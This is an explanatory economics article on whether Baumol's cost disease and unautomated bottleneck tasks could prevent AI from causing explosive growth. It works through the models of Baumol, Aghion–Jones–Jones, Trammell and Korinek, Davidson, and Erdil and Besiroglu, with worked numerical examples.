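# Baumol's cost disease and bottleneck tasks as an objection to explosive growth from AI

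## Baumol's cost disease and how it limits growth

Some economists argue that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot cause explosive economic growth, because the tasks it fails to automate or improve will absorb most spending and limit total output. The argument extends Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When productivity grows faster in some activities than in others, the slower ones become relatively more expensive and often take a growing share of spending.

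In this debate, a task is one of the many pieces of work that together produce output, such as writing code or lifting a patient. Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30 per cent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, doubling in about 23 years. At 30 per cent, it would double in under three years.

The case for expecting explosive growth starts from the scarcity of workers. A firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If machines could also do the work of those people, this limit would disappear. The economy could reinvest its output in chips and robots that act as workers, and these would produce more output to reinvest. The stock of machines could double as fast as factories could build it, whereas human populations take decades to double. AI systems that do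 the work of scientists would speed up growth further. They would multiply along with output, their discoveries would make every machine more productive, and the extra output would fund more research.

Someone who raises the cost disease can accept nearly all of this. Machines may become extremely productive at some tasks, but the worry is about the tasks they can't do.

### Baumol's two-sector model

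Baumol came to the problem while trying to explain, with his Princeton colleague William Bowen, why orchestras, theatres, and opera and dance companies were always short of money. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, pointed out that output per hour in the American economy had risen by about 2 per cent a year for half a century. A car maker can raise pay by 2 per cent a year and cover the cost from the extra cars. An orchestra can't, because what it sells is the performers' labour. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes the book's best-known illustration: a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes three hours of human labour, and nobody has found a way to reduce that by much. But the players could take other jobs, so their pay has to roughly keep up with everyone else's. At 2 per cent a year, the labour cost of the quartet rises 2.7-fold in fifty years, while the labour cost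 of a car stays the same.

The economist Peter Albin, in a review of the book, called its data fragmentary but thought the theory had "enormous force" even without them. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) gave the theory its general form. Its essential premise is that activities differ in their technological structure. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how much labour went into it, so manufacturers can cut the labour year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is nearly the product itself, and customers treat less of it as lower quality. Baumol said the difference was one of degree, since the jet aeroplane had raised the productivity of professors who fly across the country to give a lecture.

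The model has two sectors. Labour is the only cost, and both sectors pay the same wage. Output per worker is constant in the stagnant sector (1) and grows at rate r in the progressive sector (2):

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, t is time, and a and b are constants. If the wage is W, a unit of the stagnant good costs W/a to make and a unit of the progressive good costs W/(beʳᵗ). The relative cost of the stagnant good is therefore (b/a)eʳᵗ, which rises at rate r without limit. The wage cancels out, so the rate at which pay rises does not affect this ratio, provided pay rises equally in both sectors.

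The effect on growth depends on how buyers divide their spending between the two goods. If they always spend the same share on each, the share of workers in each sector also stays constant, and output of the stagnant good shrinks towards nothing relative to the other. Baumol thought this had happened to large stately houses, and that hand-worked furniture had become a small luxury trade. Total growth need not slow in this case, because the progressive sector keeps both its workers and its growth rate.

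Now suppose buyers insist on the two goods in a fixed ratio. The progressive sector needs fewer and fewer workers to hold up its side, and the stagnant sector can expand only by taking them on. If K is the number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker at the start, the ratio at time t is Keʳᵗ. With a total workforce of L, this leaves

L₂ = L/(1 + Keʳᵗ)

in the progressive sector, a number that falls towards zero. Output of both goods can now grow only as fast as the stagnant sector's workforce, which works out as

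growth rate = r/(1 + Keʳᵗ).

Total growth is r, the rate of productivity growth in the progressive sector, multiplied by the share of workers still in that sector. If r is 2 per cent and workers are evenly split between the two sectors at first, total growth starts at 1 per cent a year. It falls to 0.54 per cent after fifty years and 0.24 per cent after a hundred, even though productivity in the progressive sector keeps rising by 2 per cent a year.

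In a simple example of this limit, an economy has 100 workers and two goods, A and B, which people always use in equal amounts. Each worker can make one unit of either good, so the economy makes 50 of each. Then a new invention lets workers make B ten times as fast. Ten workers must now make A for every one who makes B, so 10/11 of the workforce makes A, and output rises to 90.9 of each.

| Productivity gain in B | Workers making A | Workers making B | Output of each good |
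|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2-fold | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10-fold | 90.9 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| 100-fold | 99.0 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| Infinite | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The tenfold gain raises output by 82 per cent. Any further gain, even making B for free, adds at most another 10 per cent. Faster progress in B brings the economy to this ceiling sooner but does not raise it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later replaced the two goods with a long list of tasks, some of which machines can do. In that form, the argument becomes the objection to explosive growth from AI.

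"Disease" is a slightly misleading word for what has happened to these 100 people. After the tenfold gain, the price of A relative to B is ten times what it was, and 91 per cent of spending goes on A. But a unit of A still takes the same number of hours of work as before, and the people now have 90.9 units of it instead of 50.

### Substitution between goods

People use few goods in a fixed ratio. When one gets cheaper, they usually shift towards it to some extent. Economists measure this shift with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which two goods or inputs are used when their relative price changes by one per cent. In the 100-worker example, σ = 0, because people use A and B in the same ratio whatever their prices.

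The value of σ determines whether spending shifts toward or away from B as B gets cheaper. If B's relative price falls by 1 per cent, people use about σ per cent more of it relative to A. Spending is price times quantity, so spending on B relative to A changes by about σ − 1 per cent. When σ is below 1, the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price, and B's share of spending shrinks. Suppose B's relative price falls to a hundredth of its old level. With σ = 0.5, people use ten times as much B relative to A, and relative spending on B falls to a tenth. With σ = 2, they use ten thousand times as much, and relative spending on B rises a hundredfold, so B comes to dominate the economy and the stagnant good, A, matters much less.

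At exactly σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, the shares stay constant. Total output has a ceiling when σ is below 1 but not when σ is 1 or higher. If total output in the 100-worker example is a blend of A and B with equal weights, then at σ = 0.5 a tenfold gain in B multiplies total output by 2.3 and an infinite gain multiplies it by 4, compared with 1.8 and 2 in the fixed-ratio case. At σ = 0.9 the ceiling is about a thousand times the starting output. At σ = 1 a tenfold gain multiplies output by 3.2, and there is no ceiling. Goods or tasks with σ below 1 are complements. The objection requires the important tasks to be complements with σ well below 1, since a ceiling a thousand times above present output would leave room for a great deal of explosive growth.

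### Rising costs, rising shares and slower growth

People often conflate three claims when they discuss the cost disease: activities with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive, these activities take a rising share of spending, and total growth slows. Each claim depends on different conditions.

The relative cost of a sector with slow productivity growth rises whenever productivity grows faster elsewhere and wages move together across sectors. The sector's share of spending rises only if σ is below 1 or people want more of its output as they get richer. Baumol cited both conditions for universities, where families kept paying as fees rose and demand for degrees grew with income. If the share rises because incomes rise, the increase is not evidence about σ.

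The claim that total growth slows is the hardest to establish. Total productivity growth is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of spending. If the progressive sector shrinks from 50 to 25 per cent of spending while its productivity growth rises from 2 to 6 per cent a year, its contribution to the total rises from 1 percentage point to 1.5. A severe cost disease can therefore coexist with accelerating growth for a while. If σ is below 1 and the stagnant sector makes no progress, growth still eventually falls towards zero as output approaches its ceiling. If the stagnant sector improves by, say, 1 per cent a year, total growth settles towards 1 per cent instead. The steep rise in the price of a university degree is therefore good evidence for the claim about costs, but rather weak evidence that growth must stall.

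Baumol counted retailing, teaching, hospitals and police work as activities whose nature permits only sporadic productivity gains, and wrote that there was "no substitute for the personal attention of a physician". He was judging by the technology of 1967, so anyone applying his model to AI has to reassess which activities are stagnant.

### Evidence from American industries

In *Baumol's Diseases*, William Nordhaus (2008) tested each claim separately, using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Relative prices clearly rose in industries with slow productivity growth. These industries' real output fell relative to other industries, yet their share of the economy rose. This shift towards slow-growing industries reduced overall productivity growth.

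The evidence supports all three claims fairly well, but the fall in relative real output counts against the fixed ratio that produces Baumol's most dramatic result. Americans shifted away from the goods that were becoming more expensive, but not enough to stop the share of slow industries from rising. A σ between 0 and 1 would produce that pattern, although rising incomes may also have contributed. The economy also kept growing throughout, despite the drag. Nothing in those five decades resembles the sudden, enormous productivity gains that people expect from AI, so applying the result to AI means extrapolating a long way.

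Uneven progress may also slow growth other than through prices. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) starts from the idea that innovation in one industry depends on improvements in the several inputs it buys. A car maker with better engine software and safety sensors still can't build a good electric car if the batteries are poor. Lithium-ion cells removed that obstacle and also made battery-powered drones possible. If inputs are complements in innovation, an industry should do worse when its suppliers advance at very different speeds, even if their average speed is the same.

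To test this, they measured total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain, in 462 US manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. An industry's TFP tended to grow faster when average TFP growth among its suppliers was higher, and slower when the variance of that growth was greater. The coefficient on the variance was −0.744, with a standard error of 0.121, and a doubling of the variance went with growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. As would be expected if bottlenecks limit growth, progress among the slowest suppliers helped an industry, while progress among the fastest, with the average held constant, hurt it.

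The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries had roughly tripled since the mid-1970s, with computers and electronics accounting for much of the rise. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if supplier variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 would have averaged 6.5 per cent per five-year period instead of 3.3 per cent, enough to explain most of the productivity slowdown. They call the magnitudes "suggestive but far from definitive", since a shock that hits an industry and its suppliers together could create the same correlation. As a partial check, they predicted the variance among American suppliers from productivity in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and got a very similar but less precise coefficient. They also found a matching pattern in patents, which price changes are unlikely to explain.

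If the finding is right, it applies most directly to the research half of the case for explosive growth. Fast progress in software and chips would yield fewer new products than its speed suggests until the lagging inputs caught up. Clearing a major bottleneck would also produce a burst of growth.

This finding may not be right, however. According to Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, the study's productivity figures look very different from those in other datasets, and its results do not address well-known changes in American productivity growth, such as the speed-up of the mid-1990s. Correcting some anomalies in the figures strengthened the original result, if anything. But when Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with better data, uneven progress among suppliers looked mildly good for growth. Their data divide the economy into broader industries, which could easily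 hide a bottleneck in something as narrow as electronic connectors. For now, the sign of the effect depends on which dataset one trusts, so it is much weaker evidence for the objection than the price and share movements that Nordhaus documented.

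## The Aghion–Jones–Jones model of automation

Baumol took as given which activities were stagnant. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, let that change over time. In their model, people do every task at first, and machines take over one task after another. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with machines like the spinning jenny, so the model has to fit two centuries of automation before anyone uses it to predict the future.

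### Zeira's model and the steadiness of growth

Their starting point is a simpler model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), Zeira was mainly trying to explain why productivity differs so much between countries. Aghion and colleagues use a stripped-down version. Each unit of a task takes one unit of labour, or one unit of capital if a suitable machine exists, and tasks combine as in the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1). Output is then

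Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the general level of technology. The exponent α measures how much of the work machines do, and it is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If A grows at rate g, output per person grows in the long run at

g/(1 − α).

Growth exceeds g because people invest part of any extra output in more capital, which produces more output. The more tasks machines can do, the stronger this feedback is. If g is 1.33 per cent a year, growth is 2 per cent when α is one third, 4 per cent when α is two thirds, and 13 per cent when α is 0.9.

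History does not fit this. Machines took over an enormous amount of work in the twentieth century, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen. But average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, according to slides from the Hoover Institution (2025), and capital's share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested that new tasks for people appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Zeira (2005), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, added services that people mostly provide themselves, and found that labour's income fell in manufacturing without its overall share falling. Aghion and colleagues also base their explanation on the work that machines have not taken over, and use the cost disease to explain why that work matters so much.

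### Automation when tasks are complements

Their main change to Zeira's model is to make tasks complements:

Y = A[∫X(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

X(i) is the amount of task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so ρ = −1 means σ = 0.5. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and capital and labour spread evenly over their own tasks, this becomes

Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

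Because ρ is negative, a scarce task adds a large term inside the brackets, and the outer exponent turns a large sum into a small output. Aghion and colleagues call such tasks "weak links".

For example, suppose ρ = −1, machines do 90 per cent of tasks and people do the other 10 per cent, with one unit of each task done at first. If machines become m times as productive while the labour in each human task stays fixed, output is 1/(0.9/m + 0.1), compared with m^0.9 in the Cobb–Douglas case.

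| Productivity of machines | Output, ρ = −1 | Automated tasks' share of spending, ρ = −1 | Output, Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% | 63 |
| Infinite | 10 | 0% | Infinite |

If ρ = −1 and machines are already 100 times as productive, further improvements in them can add at most 9 per cent to output. The ceiling would be higher if displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks.

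### The race over capital's share

Two opposing forces determine capital's share of income in this model. Capital's income divided by labour's income is

(β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Automating more tasks raises β, the share of tasks done by machines, and with it the ratio of capital income to labour income. Accumulating capital lowers that ratio because it makes machine output cheaper and tasks are complements. If ρ = −1, machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital for each unit of labour, capital earns a third of all income. If machines then take over another tenth of all tasks, capital's share rises to 53 per cent. It falls back to a third if capital then grows to 4.5 units per unit of labour.

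The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. Aghion and colleagues admit they have no strong views on this, so they try several paths. In the most striking one, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so β approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. At 1 per cent a year, half the tasks are left after about 70 years and a tenth after 230.

Growth settles at a steady rate on this path. The workforce stays the same size but concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. With ρ = −1, each halving of the remaining tasks doubles the labour in each one and halves the number of tasks holding output back. Together, these changes are equivalent to a fourfold increase in the workforce. Automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year therefore produces long-run growth of 2 per cent a year, without any other technical progress. Oddly, automation in this model acts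 like an improvement in workers, while the capital stock becomes less effective because it has to cover more tasks.

Capital's share settles down too. In the simulation that Aghion and colleagues present, it climbs from zero to about one third, while people earn the other two thirds for doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks. What machines make has become cheap, and the rest is still essential. There is nothing special about one third, however. If s is the fraction of output that people invest, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and g is now the growth rate of output, capital's share approaches

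((g + δ)/s)^(−ρ)

With ρ = −1, capital's long-run share of income is one third if the economy grows 2 per cent a year, capital depreciates 5 per cent a year and people invest 21 per cent of output. If they invested 35 per cent instead, capital's share would be one fifth.

The result breaks down if automation is too fast, a limit stated in a footnote to the paper. If A = 1, 21 per cent of output is invested and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, the capital stock can grow by at most 16 per cent a year in the long run. If more than about 8 per cent of the remaining tasks became automatable each year, capital would be the scarce input. Its share of income would approach 100 per cent, and the economy would grow as fast as it could build machines.

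A more serious limitation is that all technical progress in this example is automation. Real machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when farmers replaced early tractors with better ones. If A grows as well, steady growth is no longer the normal outcome. In another of the paper's simulations, A grows by 2 per cent a year and automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates, because it equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital, and β keeps rising.

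The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* includes a public review of the chapter by the economist Philip Trammell. He thought the model was arguably the most reasonable stylised account of past automation, and therefore "a powerful argument for the classic view" that AI will bring more of the same. That seems right up to a point, but the model produces steady growth because Aghion, Jones and Jones assume a steady rate of automation, and they give no reason why AI should keep to that rate.

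### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues then apply the same model to research. To keep things simple, they let people alone make the goods, so that Y = AL, and write the growth of technology as

dA/dt = A^φ × research input

The research input, like output, combines many complementary tasks. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative.

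When σ and φ are both below 1, automating some research tasks and then stopping has only a level effect. Growth jumps but soon falls back as researchers become the scarce input again. It stays higher only while machines keep taking over tasks. For example, if φ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, a constant number of researchers can sustain growth of 2 per cent a year as long as machines take over 0.5 per cent of the remaining research tasks each year.

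With σ = 1, a one-off increase in automation raises growth permanently, as in Zeira's model, because capital keeps accumulating and production now depends more on it. With σ above 1, research can proceed with capital alone, and under fairly general conditions output becomes infinite in finite time, even if automation never advances further. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

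Trammell criticizes this part for treating automation as coming from outside the model, although it is presumably a product of research. If better technology leads to more automation of research, growth can become explosive for some parameter values. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

### Full automation and finite-time singularities

If machines can do every task in making goods, labour drops out and output becomes Y = AK. Machines now build more machines, and output grows at

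g + sA − δ,

where g is once again the growth rate of A. Suppose that each machine produces a third of its own cost in output each year, that A grows by 2 per cent a year, and that investment and wear are 21 and 5 per cent as before. Growth starts at 4 per cent a year, reaches 11 per cent after 35 years and 25 per cent after 70. It goes on rising without limit, but output is still finite at any given date.

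Automating all of research can have a more extreme effect. The equation for technology becomes dA/dt = K·A^φ. Capital grows along with output, and output grows along with A, so technology behaves roughly as if

dA/dt = c·A^(1+φ),

where c is a constant. The growth rate of A is then c·A^φ, which rises as A rises if φ is above 0. With c at 2 per cent a year, φ at 0.5 and A starting at 1, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 100 years. This is a finite-time singularity. Infinite output is physically impossible, but as Trammell points out, so presumably is exponential growth that lasts forever. The equation is still useful as a guide to when growth would speed up, and roughly how sharply.

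With σ below 1, both results require machines to do every task in the sector concerned. If people still have to do some of them, labour eventually limits output. In the Cobb–Douglas case, partial automation can be enough. Let α be the fraction of goods tasks that machines do, and let β now be the fraction of research tasks. In the simplest version, a 1 per cent rise in A eventually raises capital by 1/(1 − α) per cent, because better technology leaves more output to invest. A 1 per cent rise in capital eventually raises A by β/(1 − φ) per cent, through research. One trip round this loop multiplies the original rise by

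γ = 1/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ)

If γ is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, and output becomes infinite in finite time. When α, β and φ are all one half, γ is 2.

This result is correct, but its original proof contained an error. In an annotated copy of the 2019 book chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones marks the last step as wrong and thanks Trammell for pointing this out and providing a correct proof. The printed version combines several powers of A into A^(γ−1). When α, β and φ are all one half, the printed exponent equals 1, but the correct exponent is −1/2. With a negative exponent, the step no longer shows that growth speeds up.

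*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) gives a shorter proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found when Jones gave it the problem. The proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. If wear is ignored, k increases each year in proportion to a power of a, and a increases in proportion to a power of k. The product of the two exponents is γ, so da/dt is eventually at least a constant times a^η, where η is above 1 exactly when γ is. This is the same kind of equation as the one with the shrinking doubling times.

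Trammell also concluded that full automation of both goods and research always produces a singularity in this model, however quickly ideas become harder to find. This is because γ rises without limit as α approaches 1, whatever the value of φ. The paper never quite states this conclusion, which Trammell thought could have been its headline result.

### Bottlenecks that could prevent a singularity

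The most obvious obstacle is that machines may never be able to do some essential tasks. If they can't and σ is below 1, a singularity is impossible, although growth could still be faster than today while automation continues. This is the usual form of the objection to explosive growth, and it no longer applies if AI automates every task.

Even if machines do all the research, ideas may get harder to find. One possible reason is that scientists have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. AI might avoid this problem because it could absorb far more knowledge than any person. Another possible reason is that the easy discoveries are running out. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman may help but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond".

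In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which implies that a 3 per cent increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about 1 per cent. If machines did all the research but production still depended on people, a 1 per cent improvement in technology would pay for about 1 per cent more research. That would improve technology by only another third of a per cent, and the feedback would die out. The returns vary widely between industries, though. In semiconductors, a 1 per cent increase in effort has been associated with an improvement of about 5 per cent, which would easily be enough for explosive growth if chip research were the only research that mattered.

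This bottleneck is much weaker if machines also make the goods. In the Cobb–Douglas case, using Bloom's estimate, γ exceeds 1 once machines do 90 per cent of goods tasks and more than 30 per cent of research tasks. Fully automating both removes the bottleneck.

Research could also slow down because it stops being profitable. In a model in an appendix to the paper, machines carry out the first stage of each invention and people carry out the second. When the machines work faster, each invention is replaced sooner, so there is less to gain by paying for the human stage.

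The only bottleneck that remains after full automation comes from natural laws, which may prevent machines from ever doing some tasks much better, even if they can do them. Computers became roughly 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power stations became only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem, which limits the fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work, leaves power stations little room to improve further. A superintelligent AI might make productivity practically infinite in 90 per cent of tasks, but if it could not improve the other 10 per cent, output from a given stock of machines would still be limited.

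This is a much looser limit on growth than a shortage of people. An economy that can't make its power stations more efficient can still build more of them. Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, output may again be proportional to the stock of machines. There would be no singularity unless the tasks that are hard to improve got radically more productive, but growth could still be explosive if the stock of machines grew fast enough. With 21 per cent of output invested and 5 per cent of machines wearing out each year, growth of 30 per cent a year would require each machine to produce about 1.7 times its own cost a year.

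The economy might eventually run short of land, energy or minerals, which machines cannot multiply in the same way. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, since natural resources account for under 5 per cent of income and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. They calculate that even if resources permanently received 5 per cent of income, automating all other work would raise long-run growth more than tenfold, for example from 2 per cent a year to about 27 per cent.

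## How far output can rise while some tasks stay unautomated

Even if unautomated tasks put a ceiling on output, an economy can grow a great deal before reaching it. Most replies to the objection between 2020 and 2025 start from the premise that some tasks may stay with people, and address how high the ceiling would be and how quickly output would approach it.

### Which assumptions speed up growth

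Trammell and Korinek's survey, which first circulated in 2020 and was published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, covers growth models that they sort by what AI changes. Their main question is whether AI will let capital replace labour well enough to drive growth by itself. In the survey, σ usually measures substitution between capital and labour as a whole, and they cite evidence that it is 1 or below today. The table gives their long-run results, assuming technology keeps improving.

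| What AI changes | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| σ rises above 1 in all production | Growth rate keeps rising |
| The same, but natural resources earn a fixed share of income | Faster but steady |
| Machines build machines unaided, σ = 1 in consumer goods | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Machines build machines unaided, σ below 1 in consumer goods | Labour still limits consumption |
| Machines do the research only, weak feedback | Somewhat faster but steady |
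| Machines do the research only, strong feedback | Finite-time singularity |
| Machines do the research only, but extra researchers soon stop helping | At most somewhat faster |
| Machines do the research only, but new inventions quickly displace old ones | Unclear |

A growth rate that keeps rising eventually passes 30 per cent, unless something else limits it. But it matters a lot where the bottleneck tasks are. Robots that build robots could multiply quickly while people still did part of the work of producing consumer goods. If σ were 1 in consumer goods and machines did a third of the work there, consumption would grow about a third as fast as the stock of machines. If σ were below 1, robots would keep accumulating, but consumption would grow only as fast as workers became more productive.

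On the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, automating research alone would raise long-run technological growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

### Davidson's answer

Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, splits the objection into two questions: whether some essential task will stay unautomated, and whether that would rule out explosive growth.

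Davidson argues that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them, including the ability to learn new tasks, would leave no task unautomated. Firms might also reorganise their work to avoid tasks that are hard to automate. Davidson admits that this is speculation.

Growth could be explosive without full automation. Suppose only people can be carers, and carers receive a small share of spending at first. Everything else could then grow enormously before care dominated the economy. Whether growth was explosive in the meantime would depend on how fast machines took over the other tasks and how fast people built more machines. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion from similar models.

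Davidson also finds it telling that none of the economy's huge number of essential tasks has yet permanently halted productivity growth. This is some evidence against a ceiling just above present output. It is weaker evidence against the Aghion–Jones–Jones version of the objection, in which tasks that are hard to improve have held growth to about 2 per cent a year without stopping it.

Davidson's report concludes that the probability of explosive growth this century is above 10 per cent. Davidson gets this figure by multiplying a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows. These are lower bounds, and elsewhere in the report Davidson estimates the probability at about 30 per cent by 2100. Davidson thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30 per cent a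 year, but had spent "very little time" on that question.

### The size of the level effect

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how large the temporary boost could be. They model an economy with many equally important, complementary tasks and a fixed stock of inputs, I, that can move between them. Before automation, output is highest when the inputs are spread evenly across the tasks, which gives Y = A × I, where Y is output and A is productivity.

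Now suppose that AI makes all but a fraction f of the tasks so cheap that they are effectively unlimited. In the formula for output, each task enters as its quantity raised to the power ρ. Since ρ is negative, an unlimited task adds nothing to the sum, and only the remaining tasks hold output back. All the inputs move to those tasks, so each one gets I/f:

Y = A[f(I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = AI·f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Because ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, output has risen by a factor of

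f^(−1/(1−σ)).

If a tenth of tasks stay unautomated, output can rise 100-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. It can rise 27-fold when σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their study of past automation.

| σ | f = 25% | f = 10% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 27 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 102 | 2,200 | 22,000 |

The gain here is 100-fold, compared with a ceiling of 10 in the earlier example, because workers whose tasks are automated now move to the remaining tasks. In both cases machines do 90 per cent of tasks and σ is 0.5, but the earlier example kept the labour in each human task fixed, so the displaced workers added nothing. When they move, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. Only those tasks limit output, so output is also ten times higher than in the earlier example. In general, moving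 the freed inputs multiplies the gain by 1/f. Without the move, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be only 2.7-fold.

How many people could move depends on practical limits. A lorry driver can't become a surgeon next month, and some would never make the change, so the two cases are best read as the ends of a range.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge other weaknesses. No machine is infinitely productive. If AI made work on the automated tasks m times as productive, and workers could still move freely, the gain with f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 would be 1/(0.9/√m + 0.1)², or 28-fold when m is 100 and 84-fold when m is 10,000.

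Computing power could also be scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, even with software as efficient as the human brain. Trammell and Korinek put the figure at about 10 million for Nvidia's chips in early 2026, but it had been doubling roughly every ten months. Another seven years at that pace would bring the number close to the size of the human workforce.

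The value of f is the bigger unknown. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this argument doesn't show f is below 25 per cent. It could be that high if, for example, AI systems were too unreliable to make important decisions without a person. With f at 25 per cent and σ at one third, the gain is only 8-fold, which they accept could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

### How long the rise takes

A 100-fold rise in output averages more than 30 per cent a year only if it takes less than about 17.6 years. The limit is 12.5 years for a 27-fold rise and just under 8 years for an 8-fold rise. A 100-fold rise spread over 50 years would average less than 10 per cent a year, which would still be unprecedented for the world economy but would not be explosive growth.

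Growth need not be even, however. When tasks are complements, automating the last ones raises growth the most, because each is a larger share of the tasks that still limit output. Suppose that σ = 0.5, machines are unlimited wherever they can work, and their share of tasks rises from zero to 90 per cent by 1 percentage point a year. Growth is then 2 per cent in the first year and 21 per cent in the last, so it never reaches 30 per cent. At 3 points a year, automation reaches 90 per cent in 30 years and growth averages 17 per cent, but it exceeds 30 per cent in each of the last four years and is 69 per cent in the final one.

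The result therefore depends heavily on whether automation slows down as it reaches harder tasks. If machines instead took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth would stay at 17 per cent for all 30 years and never become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years once AI noticeably affects the economy. At the slow end of their range, explosive growth from the level effect would need this late burst.

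They call the level effect a "worst-case scenario" argument and trust it less than their other arguments, which assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks. On that assumption, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they call any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

### Which elasticity to use

Erdil and Besiroglu take their values of σ from research on capital and labour. They cite Knoblach and colleagues, who found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy. If f is 10 per cent, this range implies a gain of between 66-fold and about 50 million-fold. The formula is so sensitive to σ near 1 that its upper results mean very little.

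A more basic problem is that the formula needs the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When a restaurant buys a dishwasher and employs one fewer person at the sink, it replaces labour with capital within a single task. Bottlenecks depend on whether extra clean plates could make up for a missing cook, and we can't infer that from the purchase.

In the Aghion–Jones–Jones model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks as long as the set of automated tasks stays the same. In practice, firms automate more tasks when machines get cheaper or wages rise. Estimates of the capital–labour elasticity that include this response will be higher than the elasticity between tasks, so using them will exaggerate the level effect. The table's rows with lower σ are probably the safer guide to a rapid change, so the gains at 0.3 deserve at least as much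 attention as those at 0.5.

Over longer periods, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Coey (2025) points out that innovation can change how well one product substitutes for another, and that high prices give people a reason to look for substitutes. For instance, recordings have become a fairly good replacement for the live string quartet in Baumol's example. Estimates based on small price changes in the past can't show how much people would substitute if most goods became nearly free.

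*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu did their work, lets users choose the strength of complementarity. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these allow AI to do more tasks, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. GATE also tracks how much work AI can do in each automated task, so AI's productivity in those tasks can be finite. Users can assume either that all displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the workforce for good. These assumptions correspond to the two ends of the range above.

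The model's creators list several omissions. The set of tasks is fixed, and productivity improves only because of AI. The model also allows only limited variety in how tasks, capital and natural resources combine. Perhaps most important here, it leaves out how people change what they buy as they get richer. Those changes are one of the two forces that can raise the share of spending on slow-growing services, so the simulation could miss part of the cost disease.

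### Demand for human-made services

People may keep doing some tasks because customers want a person to do them. Computers play chess better than anyone alive, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as other work where people may remain in demand.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same formula to this case, with f now being the share of tasks that customers value only when people do them. They think 5 to 10 per cent is realistic, with σ around 0.7, which would allow output to rise by a factor of thousands. They conclude that this preference for human work is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

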